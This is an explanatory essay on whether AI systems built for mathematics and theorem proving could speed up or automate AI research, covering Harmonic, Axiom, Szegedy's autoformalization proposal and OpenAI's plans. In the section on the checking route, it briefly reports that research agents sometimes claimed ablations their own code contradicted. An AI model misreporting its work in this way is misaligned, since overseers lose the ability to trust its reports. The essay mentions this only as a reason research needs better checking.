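# Mathematical AI as a route to automated AI research

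## The claim, the reply and what AI research consists of

Mathematical AI is the branch of AI that builds systems to solve mathematical problems and prove theorems. Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do some or all of the work of building better AI. Several companies now treat progress in mathematics as a step towards automating AI research. Harmonic, a start-up that aims to build "mathematical superintelligence" (an AI that far exceeds the best human mathematicians), says it combines automated theorem proving with recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps improve itself. Sceptics reply that machine learning, the technique behind nearly all current AI, advances mainly through experiment and engineering, so it would speed up little even if proofs became very easy to produce.

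### A strong claim and a weak one

The strong form of the claim is that an AI good enough at mathematics will become, or quickly lead to, a general intelligence, which can do AI research as well as anything else. Jeremy Avigad, who directs an institute for computer-aided mathematical reasoning at Carnegie Mellon University, described a version of this idea in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*. He said companies are interested in the field because they see combining the insights of machine learning with the precision of mathematics as the key to general intelligence. Carina Hong, who founded the start-up Axiom, likewise told Thought Economics that an AI mathematician is a starting point for broader reasoning.

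The argument is that a proof is a long chain of reasoning that a single bad step ruins, so a system that finds hard proofs must reason reliably over long stretches. Mathematics also supplies endless problems with checkable solutions, so training can continue after human examples run out. If the resulting ability is general, it should work for designing an experiment or finding a bug as well as for number theory. The argument depends on that generality. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, consider it possible that AI systems will become superhuman in narrow domains, including mathematics, long before they do so generally.

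The weak claim is only that mathematical AI speeds up AI research somewhat. A better theory of how neural networks learn might spare researchers some trial and error, or a new algorithm might reduce the computation needed for a common operation. Hong also made this more modest case, suggesting that a strong mathematical system combined with a strong coding system could make progress on parts of deep-learning theory and so support an AI researcher. Few people would deny the weak claim outright. The disagreement is about the size of the speed-up, since "somewhat" could mean a 2 per cent gain or a doubling.

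### The reply: run it and see

An optimiser is the rule that changes a network's weights during training. To test a new optimiser, a researcher normally trains one network with it and another with the old optimiser, then compares the two networks. A theorem might show that the new optimiser eventually settles on a good solution, but only under assumptions that real networks often violate, and it would rarely show how well the finished model writes code. KDnuggets' *Deep Learning and the Triumph of Empiricism* (2015) had already pointed out that many of the best-performing learning algorithms of the day had no theoretical guarantees.

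Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) offers some evidence on how much thinking alone could achieve. Five current or former researchers at leading AI companies were asked to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human, for 900 times as much intellectual labour. Most of the researchers named the running time of experiments as the main remaining constraint. The guesses for the overall pace of progress ranged from 2 to 20 times the present one, far less than a 900-fold increase but at least a doubling. The sample was small and recruited through professional networks, and the researchers stressed their uncertainty. The imagined copies could also write code and plan projects, so a system that supplied only proofs would presumably achieve less.

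The reply leaves room for theory in one place. Researchers save money by testing ideas on small models first, but these tests can mislead. One of Forethought's interviewees said that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may do nothing for the much smaller GPT-1 and GPT-2. A theory that predicted how a method behaves as models grow would make small experiments more informative. Chan, Winter and colleagues report that some extrapolation from very small models already works, and they think further research could plausibly improve it.

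### What AI researchers do all day

How far the reply holds depends on what AI research consists of. In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) spoke to eight researchers, who described a loop of hypothesis, experiment and result. One of them, for example, had spent at least a month on variants of sparse attention. Attention is the component of a language model that relates each word to the others in a text. Relating every word to every other takes a lot of computation in long texts, so sparse attention computes only some of the relations.

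The researcher first chooses a question, in this case whether the computation that long texts require is worth reducing and whether there is room for improvement. The researcher then works out on paper how many operations the sparse version saves and which relations the model can do without. The next step is to write the code, which may include a new kernel, a low-level program that runs one operation on a chip. The researcher trains models with and without the change, watches the runs for signs of failure, and interprets the results. Interpreting them carefully usually requires ablations, experiments that remove one component to measure what it contributed. After seeing the results, the researcher often returns to the code or to the question.

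Owen's interviewees regarded hypotheses and planning as vital, but their descriptions suggested that even senior people spent little time on these compared with coding and debugging. Research also involves waiting. One of Forethought's interviewees described a standing backlog of experiments that needed computing power, and the longest training runs take three months or more, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues.

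Mathematical proof rarely appears in published descriptions of AI research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between research scientists, who come up with hypotheses, design experiments and allocate computing power, and research engineers, who write the code, fix bugs and keep experiments from crashing. Neither role's list of typical tasks includes proving anything. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) breaks the work into more than sixty tasks in six categories and rates each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. It tries to be especially fine-grained about tasks that need "taste", such as deciding whether a training recipe deserves a larger run, because opinions on these tasks seem to differ.

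Researchers' work has also changed since Owen's interviews. According to Chan, Winter and colleagues, AI systems now write most of the code at AI companies, which leaves people more of their day for choosing problems and judging progress. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of research agents, found that current systems can propose hypotheses, run experiments and draft papers but are less reliable at picking consequential problems and abandoning unpromising directions.

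### Theorem proving, Lean and verifiable rewards

Theorem proving is the search for a chain of logical steps from accepted assumptions to a statement. A prover starts with the statement as its goal, applies a known rule or result to reduce it to simpler goals, and repeats this until nothing remains to prove. Many steps are possible at each point and most lead nowhere, so the difficulty is choosing among them. Averill's *Consult the Scholar* calls the task one of the oldest targets of AI research and traces attempts at it from hand-written rules to large language models. A language model can suggest promising steps because it has been trained on a great deal of written mathematics, but it can also produce a fluent proof with a gap in its logic.

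Lean is a programming language that lets a computer catch such holes. The user writes both the statement and its proof as code, and a small checking program accepts this formal proof only if every step follows. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, one writes the numbers as 2*m* and 2*n* and shows that their sum equals 2(*m* + *n*); the checker rejects the proof if the rearrangement is missing. An accepted proof is guaranteed to establish the statement as written, but a person must still judge whether the statement captures what its author meant. Autoformalization, the automatic translation of ordinary mathematical text into Lean, was long hard because models had seen so little Lean code. Hong put the amount in existence at orders of magnitude below that of Python, a common programming language. This obstacle has shrunk quickly. In October and November 2026, Axiom (2026) announced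 Lean versions of the Weil conjectures, Faltings' theorem and the classification of finite simple groups, the last of which it describes as the longest proof in the history of mathematics.

A verifiable reward is a training signal that a program computes without human grading, for example by checking whether a final answer is correct, a proof is accepted or a test passes. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, the program scores them, and training makes the successful patterns more likely. Chan, Winter and colleagues credit this kind of feedback with much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding, and regard it as an open question how widely the approach generalises. AI research looks like a favourable case, since an agent can change a training program and measure what happens. But testing a change to a large model may take weeks of computing, whereas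 a computer can often check a proof in seconds.

### Four routes from mathematics to AI research

People who link mathematics to automated AI research have at least four mechanisms in mind, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

The **skill route** is the idea that reasoning ability gained on mathematics carries over to AI research. The best evidence for it would be a model that chose better experiments or debugged training code faster after extra mathematical training, with nothing else changed. Gains that stayed within mathematics would count against it. The findings so far are mixed. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compared models that had become better at mathematics and found that only some had also improved in other domains. In *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic*, Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues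 (2026) trained models on worked solutions that shared either a topic with the target problems (such as probability) or a method of reasoning (such as counting the same thing in two ways). Solutions with a shared method led to better performance in all 40 comparisons, across five base models. The experiment did not test transfer beyond mathematics. If the pattern holds there too, mathematical training would help with the parts of AI research that use the same methods of reasoning as mathematics, and perhaps with no others.

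Choosing experiments is the hard part of AI research for this route to automate, and skill at it can now be measured. *TasteVal* (2026) has AI models and human experts propose experiments under the same computing budget, then compares how much computing each needs to reach a given score. A model that needs 10 GPU hours (hours of work by one AI chip) to reach the same score as an expert who needs 20 has a "compute multiplier" of 2. Running this test before and after mathematical training would come close to settling whether the training improves a model's choice of experiments.

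On the **results route**, new theorems or algorithms found by AI directly improve machine learning. Good evidence for this route would be a result that a laboratory adopted in training its large models, with an ablation showing how much it saved. A theorem that explains a method already in wide use is weaker evidence, because it may not change practice. If mathematical results contributed little to past progress, that would count against the route, though it would not show what a far larger supply of results could do.

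In the **methods route**, laboratories develop training methods and systems of cooperating agents on mathematics, where checking is easy, and then reuse them to automate research. The theorems themselves need not be useful. A documented case of such reuse would support this route, especially if the system then did well at research tasks with no exact checker. The route looks weaker if the methods stop working without a checker, or if coding, which has its own automatic tests, would have worked just as well for developing them.

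The **checking route** relies on formal proofs to make AI-written code and research trustworthy enough to automate. Harmonic's founders hope to verify all safety-critical software, according to Sequoia Capital's podcast *Training Data*. AI research does need better checking. The speaker in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk on using agents to study the inner workings of AI models, reported that by 2025 the bottleneck had moved from running experiments to reviewing them, and that agents sometimes claimed ablations that their own code contradicted. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, similarly expect that human work could shift towards verifying that experiments were designed and run correctly. A proof can guarantee that a kernel multiplies matrices correctly for every permitted input. It doesn't show that the experiment addressed a sensible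 question or that a gain on a small model will survive on a large one. The case for this route would therefore be stronger if laboratories could safely drop human review wherever proofs exist, and weaker if the serious errors were in parts of the research that no one can state formally.

The strong claim needs either the skill route or a methods route that works far beyond mathematics. Any of the four routes would be enough to support the weak claim.

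### The arithmetic of a partial speed-up

A short formula shows why the sceptics expect so little from cheap proofs. Let *p* be the share of the work that a tool affects and *s* the factor by which the tool speeds that share up. If the whole job used to take one unit of time, the unaffected part still takes 1 − *p* and the affected part now takes *p*/*s*. The overall speed-up is therefore

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

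Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. If proofs make up 5 per cent of AI research and become instant, *p*/*s* falls to zero and S is 1/0.95, so research as a whole goes about 1.05 times as fast. Blekhman makes the same point about reading the literature and forming hypotheses in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*. If these tasks take 5 per cent of a project, doing them 100 times faster shortens it by less than 5 per cent. One of Owen's interviewees guessed that an AI able to carry out well-defined experiments would automate work that takes 60 per cent of their time, which would limit the speedup to 2.5 times.

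Much of the disagreement between the strong claim and the reply is therefore about the value of *p*. People who imagine a machine that only proves theorems will put it at a few per cent, while those who believe in the skill route will put it near 1, because they expect the same machine to write the code and plan the experiments as well.

The formula also assumes that tasks happen one after another. But a researcher can derive something while an experiment runs, in which case a faster derivation may save no time. The value of *p* is also uncertain. *AI's most important number has never been measured* argues that published estimates of how much work humans must do come from studies of how people spend their time now, and that none measures the minimum amount of human work required.

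Above all, the formula holds the mix of work fixed, and that mix may change if proofs become easy to produce. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, allowed for this when it surveyed 349 technical workers about their gains from AI. It tried to measure how much more value they were creating, rather than how much faster they worked, because the two can differ when a new tool changes which tasks people take on. If researchers have written few proofs because proofs took so much effort, the 5 per cent is a poor guide to what proofs could do. Suppose that experiments take up 60 per cent of a project, and that easier theory lets researchers skip a third of them. Together with instant proofs, this cuts the total time to 0.75 of the original and gives a speed-up of 1.33, mostly from work the original *p* did not cover. If theory predicts badly which experiments are safe to skip, researchers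 will have to run them anyway, and the speed-up falls back to 1.05.

The mix can also shift in the other direction. In what Toner and colleagues call the "expanding pie" model, each round of automation reveals new kinds of work AI systems cannot yet do, so people remain central even when progress is fast. Epoch AI also concedes that future systems might make progress in ways that look nothing like present research, in which case a list of today's tasks, and any *p* calculated from it, would not reflect the work behind that progress.

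## Harmonic and Axiom, companies that start from mathematics

The idea that a machine could reach general intelligence through mathematics is older than either company. In *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Christian Szegedy, then a researcher at Google, proposed starting with autoformalization. In his 2019 draft of the paper, he predicted that machines would surpass humans in general reasoning within a decade, and said the best chance of getting there was to build a superhuman mathematician first. Axiom's Carina Hong includes his work in her history of the field.

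### Szegedy's argument

Szegedy defined mathematics broadly enough to include anything people can specify precisely, so working out how much memory a program needs is mathematical reasoning, just as number theory is. He thought a system that could learn to reason in virtually any area of mathematics would probably also learn to handle any precisely formalized science. Strong results in a single branch would not be enough, because engineers might have built the system for that branch alone.

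Such a system needs an enormous range of problems to train on. Very little mathematics had been formalized by 2019, and people were slow to formalize more. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took more than 20 person-years. A machine could instead invent its own theorems, but nobody knows how to define an interesting theorem well enough to guide the search. The machine might also develop a web of definitions that humans would struggle to decipher. Textbooks and papers are full of mathematics that people have already found worth proving, so Szegedy concluded that the machine had to learn to read them.

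He expected reading and proving to improve each other. A stronger prover can fill larger gaps in a textbook argument, which lets the system translate more of the book, and the translated theorems give the prover more to practise on. The same system could then learn a programming language and turn a plain English description into a formal specification, a program, and a proof that the program meets the specification. Other AI systems could use it as their reasoning component.

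The simplest version of this loop can reward wrong translations. In that version, a translator turns each textbook statement into several formal candidates and keeps whichever one the prover can prove. A translator that rendered every theorem as 1 = 1 would succeed every time, and further training would reinforce the mistake. Szegedy also worried that the loop might be too weak to start improving, or that it might master one branch of mathematics without ever extending to another.

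His remedy was to translate only approximately. One neural network maps each formal statement *s* to a list of numbers, *e*(*s*), so that statements with similar meanings get similar numbers. A second network takes an image of a page *p* and predicts the numbers, *a*(*p*), that the correct formal version would have. The system then derives new theorems from those it has already proved, and searches for a theorem *s* with *e*(*s*) close to *a*(*p*). When it finds a nontrivial match, the page and the theorem become a new training example for the second network. Every candidate is a proved theorem, and the search can make progress even where the translation is poor.

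A simpler method worked. *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022), by Wu, Jiang, Szegedy and colleagues, showed that language models could translate 25.3 per cent of a set of competition problems perfectly into formal statements. Four years later, AI agents are formalizing some of the longest proofs in mathematics, so Szegedy's forecast about autoformalization has held up well.

His larger argument has held up less well. He expected formalization to produce general reasoning, but language models trained on all kinds of text have mostly become good at reasoning first and at formalization later. Claude, a general-purpose model, wrote a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*.

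The argument's weakest point for AI research is its requirement that someone first formalize the subject. Researchers have no formal statement of what makes a model's answer helpful or what makes a question worth a month of computing time. By 2025 Szegedy had moved to the start-up Morph Labs and was describing a somewhat narrower benefit. In TWIML AI's *Autoformalization and Verifiable Superintelligence with Christian Szegedy*, he presented formal methods as a source of verifiable data for training models that surpass human scientists in specialised domains.

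### What the founders claim

Harmonic's founders start from the observation that people check an answer by checking the reasoning behind it. They call mathematics the language of reasoning and expect mathematical superintelligence to greatly accelerate science and engineering. They also say that developing such models will advance AI research and lead to more powerful systems in other domains, but they give little detail about how it would lead to those systems. Most of their founding statement is about reliability. They say current models are often as confident about wrong answers as about right ones, which rules them out for most safety-critical work, while a model that reasons formally would produce output with a guarantee.

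Hong made the bolder claim that "math is AGI" (artificial general intelligence) in Madrona's *AGI Needs Formal Reasoning. Carina Hong is Building it at Axiom*, an interview with one of her investors. One of several practical reasons she gave for starting with mathematics was speed. A laboratory that runs physical experiments waits a long time for each result, whereas a mathematical system can try, fail and try again quickly. This is an advantage for developing a reasoning system, but it would not carry over to AI research itself, where the system would still have to wait for training runs.

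Hong also sees an advantage in the shortage of Lean code. Coding models could improve for a long time by learning from published programs, whereas Axiom ran short of data early and had to work out how to create more. Hong thinks meeting such obstacles sooner lets a company fix them sooner. If the fixes are general, they could help wherever human examples run out, which is an argument for the methods route. But they will help much less in fields without a checker if they depend on Lean to check new examples.

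Her remaining reason is commercial. Data about chips and software is valuable, so its owners charge for it or keep it, while mathematics is more or less free. If mathematical skill transfers, a company that trains on mathematics can enter those markets without collecting their data first. Hong said the transfer is not universal, since mathematical training won't produce a good writer or poet. In Thought Economics' *Superintelligent AI Mathematician*, she said that a model that is strong at mathematics is likely to be strong at coding, and that a model that excels at both is often good at the detail of legal reasoning.

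AI research falls somewhere between these examples. It includes coding, which Hong expects to benefit, and judgements about what is worth trying, which may be more like writing. She told Madrona that an AI able to do AI research is not far off, but said this could mean anything from publishing conference papers to matching a researcher at a leading laboratory. She said this while explaining what is special about coding. She called coding, but not mathematics, "autocatalytic", because better coding systems help to build better ones.

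Other start-ups are also working on autoformalization. Topos Institute (2026) names Math Inc. and Logical Intelligence alongside Harmonic and Axiom in an overview of the technology's progress in 2025. That progress doesn't by itself show that the resulting ability is general.

### Proofs as programs

Hong calls mathematics and code twins, and the technical basis for this is the Curry–Howard correspondence, which matches every proposition with a type of data and every proof with a program that produces data of that type. Take the proposition "if A and B are both true, then B and A are both true". A proof that A and B are both true is a pair, (*a*, *b*), in which *a* is a proof of A and *b* is a proof of B. To prove the proposition, one needs a way of turning any such pair into a proof of "B and A". The following program does it:

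swap(*a*, *b*) = (*b*, *a*)

The program is the proof, so to check the proof, a computer only has to confirm that swap takes a pair of the first type and returns a pair of the second. Many programming languages make the same kind of check before they run a program. Lean checks proofs this way.

An ordinary program usually proves something much less interesting. A function that sorts a list of numbers has the type "takes a list, returns a list", and so does a function that throws the list away and returns an empty one. For the type to specify sorting, the programmer has to add the conditions that the output is in order and contains exactly the numbers in the input. The program must then come with evidence that both conditions hold, and producing that evidence is theorem proving. In *'Math Is AGI'* (Konrad, 2026), Hong describes the difference as computation giving an output and a proof giving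 a property.

The correspondence explains why a company can use its mathematical prover on software instead of building a new one, since a claim about a program is a theorem like any other. It is much weaker evidence that a system good at mathematics will be good at programming. Much of programming is deciding what the software should do and making it work with other software, and neither task begins with a precise statement to prove. In the 2019 draft, Szegedy called the correspondence much less practical than another link between proofs and programs, which is that people already write proofs for these systems as scripts of commands.

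### From a problem to a checked proof

The systems start by translating a problem into formal language. A researcher gives AxiomProver, Axiom's system, a problem in ordinary language, and the system writes it in Lean and develops a proof, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). If the translation drops a condition, Lean will accept a proof of a different theorem. Topos Institute lists four challenges for autoformalization at scale, and the first is whether the formal version is the same as the original.

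The next task is to break the problem into lemmas, smaller results that lead to the main one. Harmonic's *One month in* gives an example from the 2001 International Mathematical Olympiad. The problem concerns four whole numbers with *a* > *b* > *c* > *d* > 0 that satisfy

*ac* + *bd* = (*b* + *d* + *a* − *c*)(*b* + *d* − *a* + *c*)

and asks for a proof that *ab* + *cd* is not prime. Harmonic gave Aristotle, its system, the formal statement and a proof in English. Aristotle turned each sentence of the English proof into a Lean step. It assumed that *ab* + *cd* is prime, rearranged the equation to get *b*² + *bd* + *d*² = *a*² − *ac* + *c*², and used this to show that *ac* + *bd* divides (*ab* + *cd*)(*ad* + *bc*). That leads to two cases, both of which contradict the ordering of the four numbers.

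When there is no English proof to follow, the system can write one first. Hong described "Draft, Sketch, and Prove", in which a model drafts an informal proof, converts it into a Lean outline with gaps, and tries to fill them. She pointed out that formal systems therefore improve when ordinary language models get better at informal reasoning. This complicates the case for starting from formal mathematics, because some of these systems' skill comes from general models.

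A prover fills a gap by searching. *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) describes the usual design, in which a model proposes tactics (commands that carry out a step of a proof) and a search procedure combines them. The prover can also draw on a large library of existing results. In the olympiad example, the rearrangement needed a single tactic for linear arithmetic, but a harder lemma may need hundreds of steps. Aristotle uses Monte Carlo tree search, which tries lines of proof that have looked promising more often but still samples some of the others. Hong considered this an expensive method for a start-up and doubted it was the only way.

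When Lean rejects a step, the system tries something else, and the results can then serve as training data. SoS-VO's *Keynote*, the abstract of a talk on Aristotle, describes combining tree search, reinforcement learning and a proof assistant. New theorems can also be added to the library, making later proofs shorter. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* announced such a library in November 2026, with about 16 million lines covering a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry. Both people and AI agents can import its theorems into new proofs. This is close to the feedback loop that Szegedy wanted, but it makes the system better at producing formal mathematics, and any benefit to other kinds of work needs separate evidence.

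### What the results show

Harmonic's first published scores, now mainly of historical interest, were on MiniF2F, a set of 488 problems from school competitions and from high-school and undergraduate courses. Harmonic rewrote the problems in a newer version of Lean and divided them at random into 392 for training, 48 for validation and 48 for testing. Aristotle solved 83 per cent when it could pass simple sub-problems to outside algebra software and use the answers without checking them, and 63 per cent when the whole proof had to be in Lean. A month later the best score was 90 per cent.

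Harmonic compared itself with earlier systems on the 48 validation problems, so each problem was worth about two percentage points. The company had corrected many of the formal statements, some of which were originally trivial or impossible to prove. These corrections improved the test but made comparisons with older scores less exact. In 2025 Aristotle reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Harmonic said Aristotle was the first AI system to formally verify all its solutions, according to The Decoder's *AI startup tackles bottleneck where people spend more time checking AI content* (2025).

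Axiom's first major result came on the Putnam, an annual competition for undergraduates with 12 problems worth 10 points each. More than half of the roughly 4,000 entrants typically score zero. AxiomProver eventually solved all 12 problems from December 2025, scoring 120. Hong gave the top human score as 110 and the best score by a model working in ordinary language as 103. But AxiomProver did not have to keep to the students' time limit. According to Axiom, it solved eight problems by the end of the competition and the other four over the following days. Eight complete solutions are worth 80 points, so the best student was ahead when time ran out. AxiomProver spent 110 minutes on the first problem and produced 652 lines of Lean containing 23 theorems.

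A result on software is more direct evidence about transfer. Hong told Madrona that AxiomProver scored 98.93 per cent on a benchmark for verifying software in Lean, against 11 to 12 per cent for DeepSeek Prover and Goedel-Prover. The score shows that a prover built for mathematics can do very well at proving things about programs. But DeepSeek Prover and Goedel-Prover are mathematical provers too, so training on mathematics alone cannot explain the difference. The cause could be Axiom's training method, a stronger underlying model or more computation per problem. Proving theorems about programs in Lean is also about as close to formal mathematics as software work gets, so the skill did not have to transfer far.

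The largest result so far is the classification of finite simple groups. Groups describe symmetry mathematically, finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the classification proves that the known list of them is complete. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days and produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean. They had to resolve 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The most substantial involved the Unbalanced Group Theorem. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues found a problem in a published argument and used a different one.

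For automated AI research, how the agents worked is more interesting than the theorem. Dozens of agents sustained one project for more than three weeks, and a research programme would need similar endurance. But the conditions were unusually favourable, because the agents began with a blueprint of the proof that showed roughly which results they needed, and they could use Lean to check whether each piece was finished. Research agents would have to decide which results to pursue, and a disappointing experiment might mean that the idea was bad, the code was wrong or the model was too small.

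### What the companies sell

The companies' commercial work is much closer to theorem proving than to general assistants or research agents, which one might expect them to sell if mathematical ability were already carrying over widely. Since October 2026, Harmonic's *Aristotle* has checked programs written in C and chip designs written in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. A conventional compiler, with no AI, turns the customer's code into Lean. The customer can state a requirement in English, such as that a server's response is never longer than the request, and Aristotle writes it as a theorem. It then reports the requirement as proved, refuted with an example that makes the code fail, or unresolved.

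EconoTimes' *Harmonic Adds Formal Checks for C Software and Verilog Hardware* (2026) describes an early use of Aristotle at DIII-D, a fusion laboratory in San Diego. Researchers gave Aristotle a paper and a 254-word prompt. In four hours it recreated control software in C, wrote a version for a programmable chip, and proved that the two agree bit for bit. It also found several rare errors in a circuit design that the laboratory was already using, which the researchers said could have taken days to find by hand. Aristotle had to read a scientific paper and write working code as well as prove theorems, so this is better evidence of broad ability than a competition score.

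Axiom is also moving into hardware verification. According to Hong, checking a chip takes three to four times as long as designing it, and three to four times as many people. AxiomProver has verified parts of circuits that were too large for a standard checking tool, though not yet a whole chip. The circuit proof took hundreds of lines of Lean, whereas most of the Putnam proofs took thousands, and Hong thinks Axiom might have been able to serve the customer without winning the Putnam. That suggests customers need a competent prover that can handle large designs more than they need a superhuman mathematician. Hong still sees reasons to push the mathematics further, including software verification.

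The companies' clearest contributions to AI research concern theorem proving. Harmonic released a corrected version of MiniF2F and a technical report on Aristotle's design, *How Aristotle Achieved its IMO Gold Medal-Level Performance*. Axiom offers tools for working with Lean that people use with many models, including competitors'. These contributions should help other groups build provers. In May 2026, Axios counted five journals that had accepted work containing AxiomProver's proofs, and the papers were in mathematics. Harmonic's list of fields that Aristotle is helping includes cryptography, topology and scientific computing, but not AI research.

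### Why a verified program is not a better model

Checking code looks like the most direct way for these products to matter to AI research. A proof of correctness lets an engineer accept an aggressive rewrite without reading every line. Harmonic reports that Aristotle produced a version of LibTomMath, a C library for arithmetic on very large numbers, that runs 31 to 38 per cent faster and provably meets the same specification as the original. Similar work has begun on the software that trains AI models. Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* describes SF-Tensor, a start-up that is formalizing the low-level language of Nvidia's chips in Lean to prove kernels correct.

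A faster kernel saves money, but its share of the training time limits how much. If one kernel accounts for a fifth of the time in a training run and becomes 1.35 times as fast, the whole run becomes about 1.05 times as fast. The trained model is no better, because the proof shows that the new kernel computes the same thing as the old one. Proofs could also prevent hidden bugs from ruining experiments, which might be the larger benefit, since researchers can lose weeks to such bugs.

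Formal proof may also make it safer to leave research agents unattended. Fonseca reports that Anthropic and Theorem, another verification company, proved isolation properties of a sandbox, an environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it. A laboratory that trusted its sandbox could let agents run more experiments without supervision. This may not require companies that specialise in mathematics. Fonseca writes that until a few months ago very few people had the expertise and time to verify a large piece of software completely, but that leading general models now write proofs well enough to remove this barrier.

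Each of these proofs covers a stated property of a defined system, under stated assumptions. The trouble is that the property AI researchers care about most is usually one they can't state. Consider a training program with a single weight, *w*, and an error of *w*²/2, which is smallest when *w* is zero. The gradient, or slope of the error, is *w* itself. At each step the program subtracts the gradient multiplied by a learning rate, η, which sets the size of the step:

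new *w* = *w* − η*w* = (1 − η)*w*

With η = 0.5, the weight halves at every step and the error shrinks towards zero. With η = 3, each new weight is −2 times the old one, so the weight doubles in size at every step and the error grows without limit. A verifier could prove that both programs subtract exactly η times the gradient, as their specification requires, even though only the first program trains the model.

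In this case a mathematician can also prove which learning rate works, because the error has a simple formula. A language model's error depends on billions of weights and a vast body of text, and a low error is only a proxy for what the laboratory wants, such as a model that writes good software or gives sound advice. No one has a formal definition of those goals to give a prover. Researchers therefore train the model both ways and compare the results, even when a proof checker has verified all the training code.

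## OpenAI's use of mathematics as a test bed for an automated researcher

OpenAI also hopes to get from mathematics to AI research, but it trains general-purpose models that reason in ordinary language instead of starting from formal proof. It sets these models mathematical problems and often translates their solutions into Lean afterwards. In an April 2026 podcast interview, transcribed in The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, Jakub Pachocki discussed the company's plan for a system with the abilities of a research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

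### The case for long proofs

OpenAI researchers Sébastien Bubeck and Ernest Ryu explained why mathematics matters to this plan in the OpenAI Podcast's *What happens now that AI is good at math?* (2026). A proof can take days or even years of reasoning, and one mistake can ruin all of it, so a system that writes long proofs must be able to find and fix its own errors. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI*, the researchers want to carry this ability over to fields such as biology and materials science. Bubeck compared this to teaching students mathematics because it forces them to think logically, not because they will go on to write proofs.

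Self-correction can greatly increase a model's chance of getting a long proof right. If a model gets each step right with probability *q*, and its errors are independent, it gets all *n* steps right with probability *q*ⁿ. At 99 per cent accuracy per step, it gets a 100-step proof right 37 per cent of the time and a 500-step proof right less than 1 per cent of the time. If it catches and repairs nine in ten of its errors, its effective accuracy rises to 99.9 per cent per step, and its chances rise to 90 per cent for the 100-step proof and 61 per cent for the 500-step proof.

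The same habit would help an agent that spends days debugging a training program. But research can also fail when an agent runs a dull experiment without error, and rechecking the work won't show that a different experiment would have been more informative.

Bubeck and Ryu's case also relies on answers being easy to check. Mathematical problems are clearly stated, and people rarely argue for long about whether a solution is right. Pachocki added that a problem can be arbitrarily hard and still have a definite answer. He finds it much easier to tell whether a model has solved a mathematical problem than whether it has written good software, which has to be well organised and handle unusual cases.

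Bubeck also argues that OpenAI's training methods are general, so he expects progress in other sciences to follow. The case depends mostly on this claim. If it is wrong, OpenAI will have built a system that excels at mathematics and will have to start again for every other field.

Bubeck measures progress in "AGI time", the length of human thinking that a model can match. By his account, models could match days or even a week of a student's thinking by April 2026, up from minutes two years earlier. The next target was weeks and months. Alex Wei, who worked on OpenAI's model for the International Mathematical Olympiad, gave more concrete times in Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025). He said that someone very good at mathematics needs a second or two for a grade-school problem, about ten minutes for a hard American high-school contest problem,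 and 90 minutes for an Olympiad problem.

Human solving time is a rough measure of difficulty. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Epoch AI that professional mathematicians would take longer than the best students to solve many Olympiad problems, partly because they wouldn't have a contest to motivate them. AGI time also leaves out how specific a system's instructions have to be, which matters for research. Pachocki distinguishes an intern from a fully automated researcher by this as well as by how long the system can work alone. A mathematical problem comes with a complete statement however long it takes to solve, so solving one is good evidence that a model can work alone for a long time but much weaker evidence that it can act on a vague request.

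Pachocki has a partial answer to this. When a problem takes a year to solve, the criterion for success is clear, but what to do on the first day is very open-ended. A model that made sensible choices on the first day, and could tell in the second month whether it was making progress, would have some of the judgement that research needs. This argument gets stronger as the problems get harder, and OpenAI's problems have become much harder since 2025.

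### From the Olympiad to a Millennium Prize problem

Three people at OpenAI began preparing for the 2025 Olympiad a few months before it took place. They used a general-purpose reasoning model, which worked under the same conditions as the contestants, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no internet or mathematical software. It solved five of the six problems and offered no answer to the sixth, scoring 35 points out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal. Wei welcomed the lack of an answer, because earlier models had been bad at recognising problems they couldn't solve.

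In February 2026 OpenAI tried a model on First Proof, a set of ten research problems that experts had solved without publishing their solutions. The company was still training the model to reason more rigorously over many hours. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the model solved two problems at first and probably at least three more as training continued. OpenAI's staff also thought its proof of another problem was correct, but changed their minds after outside experts examined it. People sometimes suggested which strategies the model should retry, and for some problems they picked the best of several attempts.

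The first result of historical importance came in May, when a general-purpose model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős, according to *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* (Shein, 2026). The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points in a set can be the same distance apart. Quanta Magazine reported that the model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, that people improved on its result within weeks, and that related techniques soon solved other important problems.

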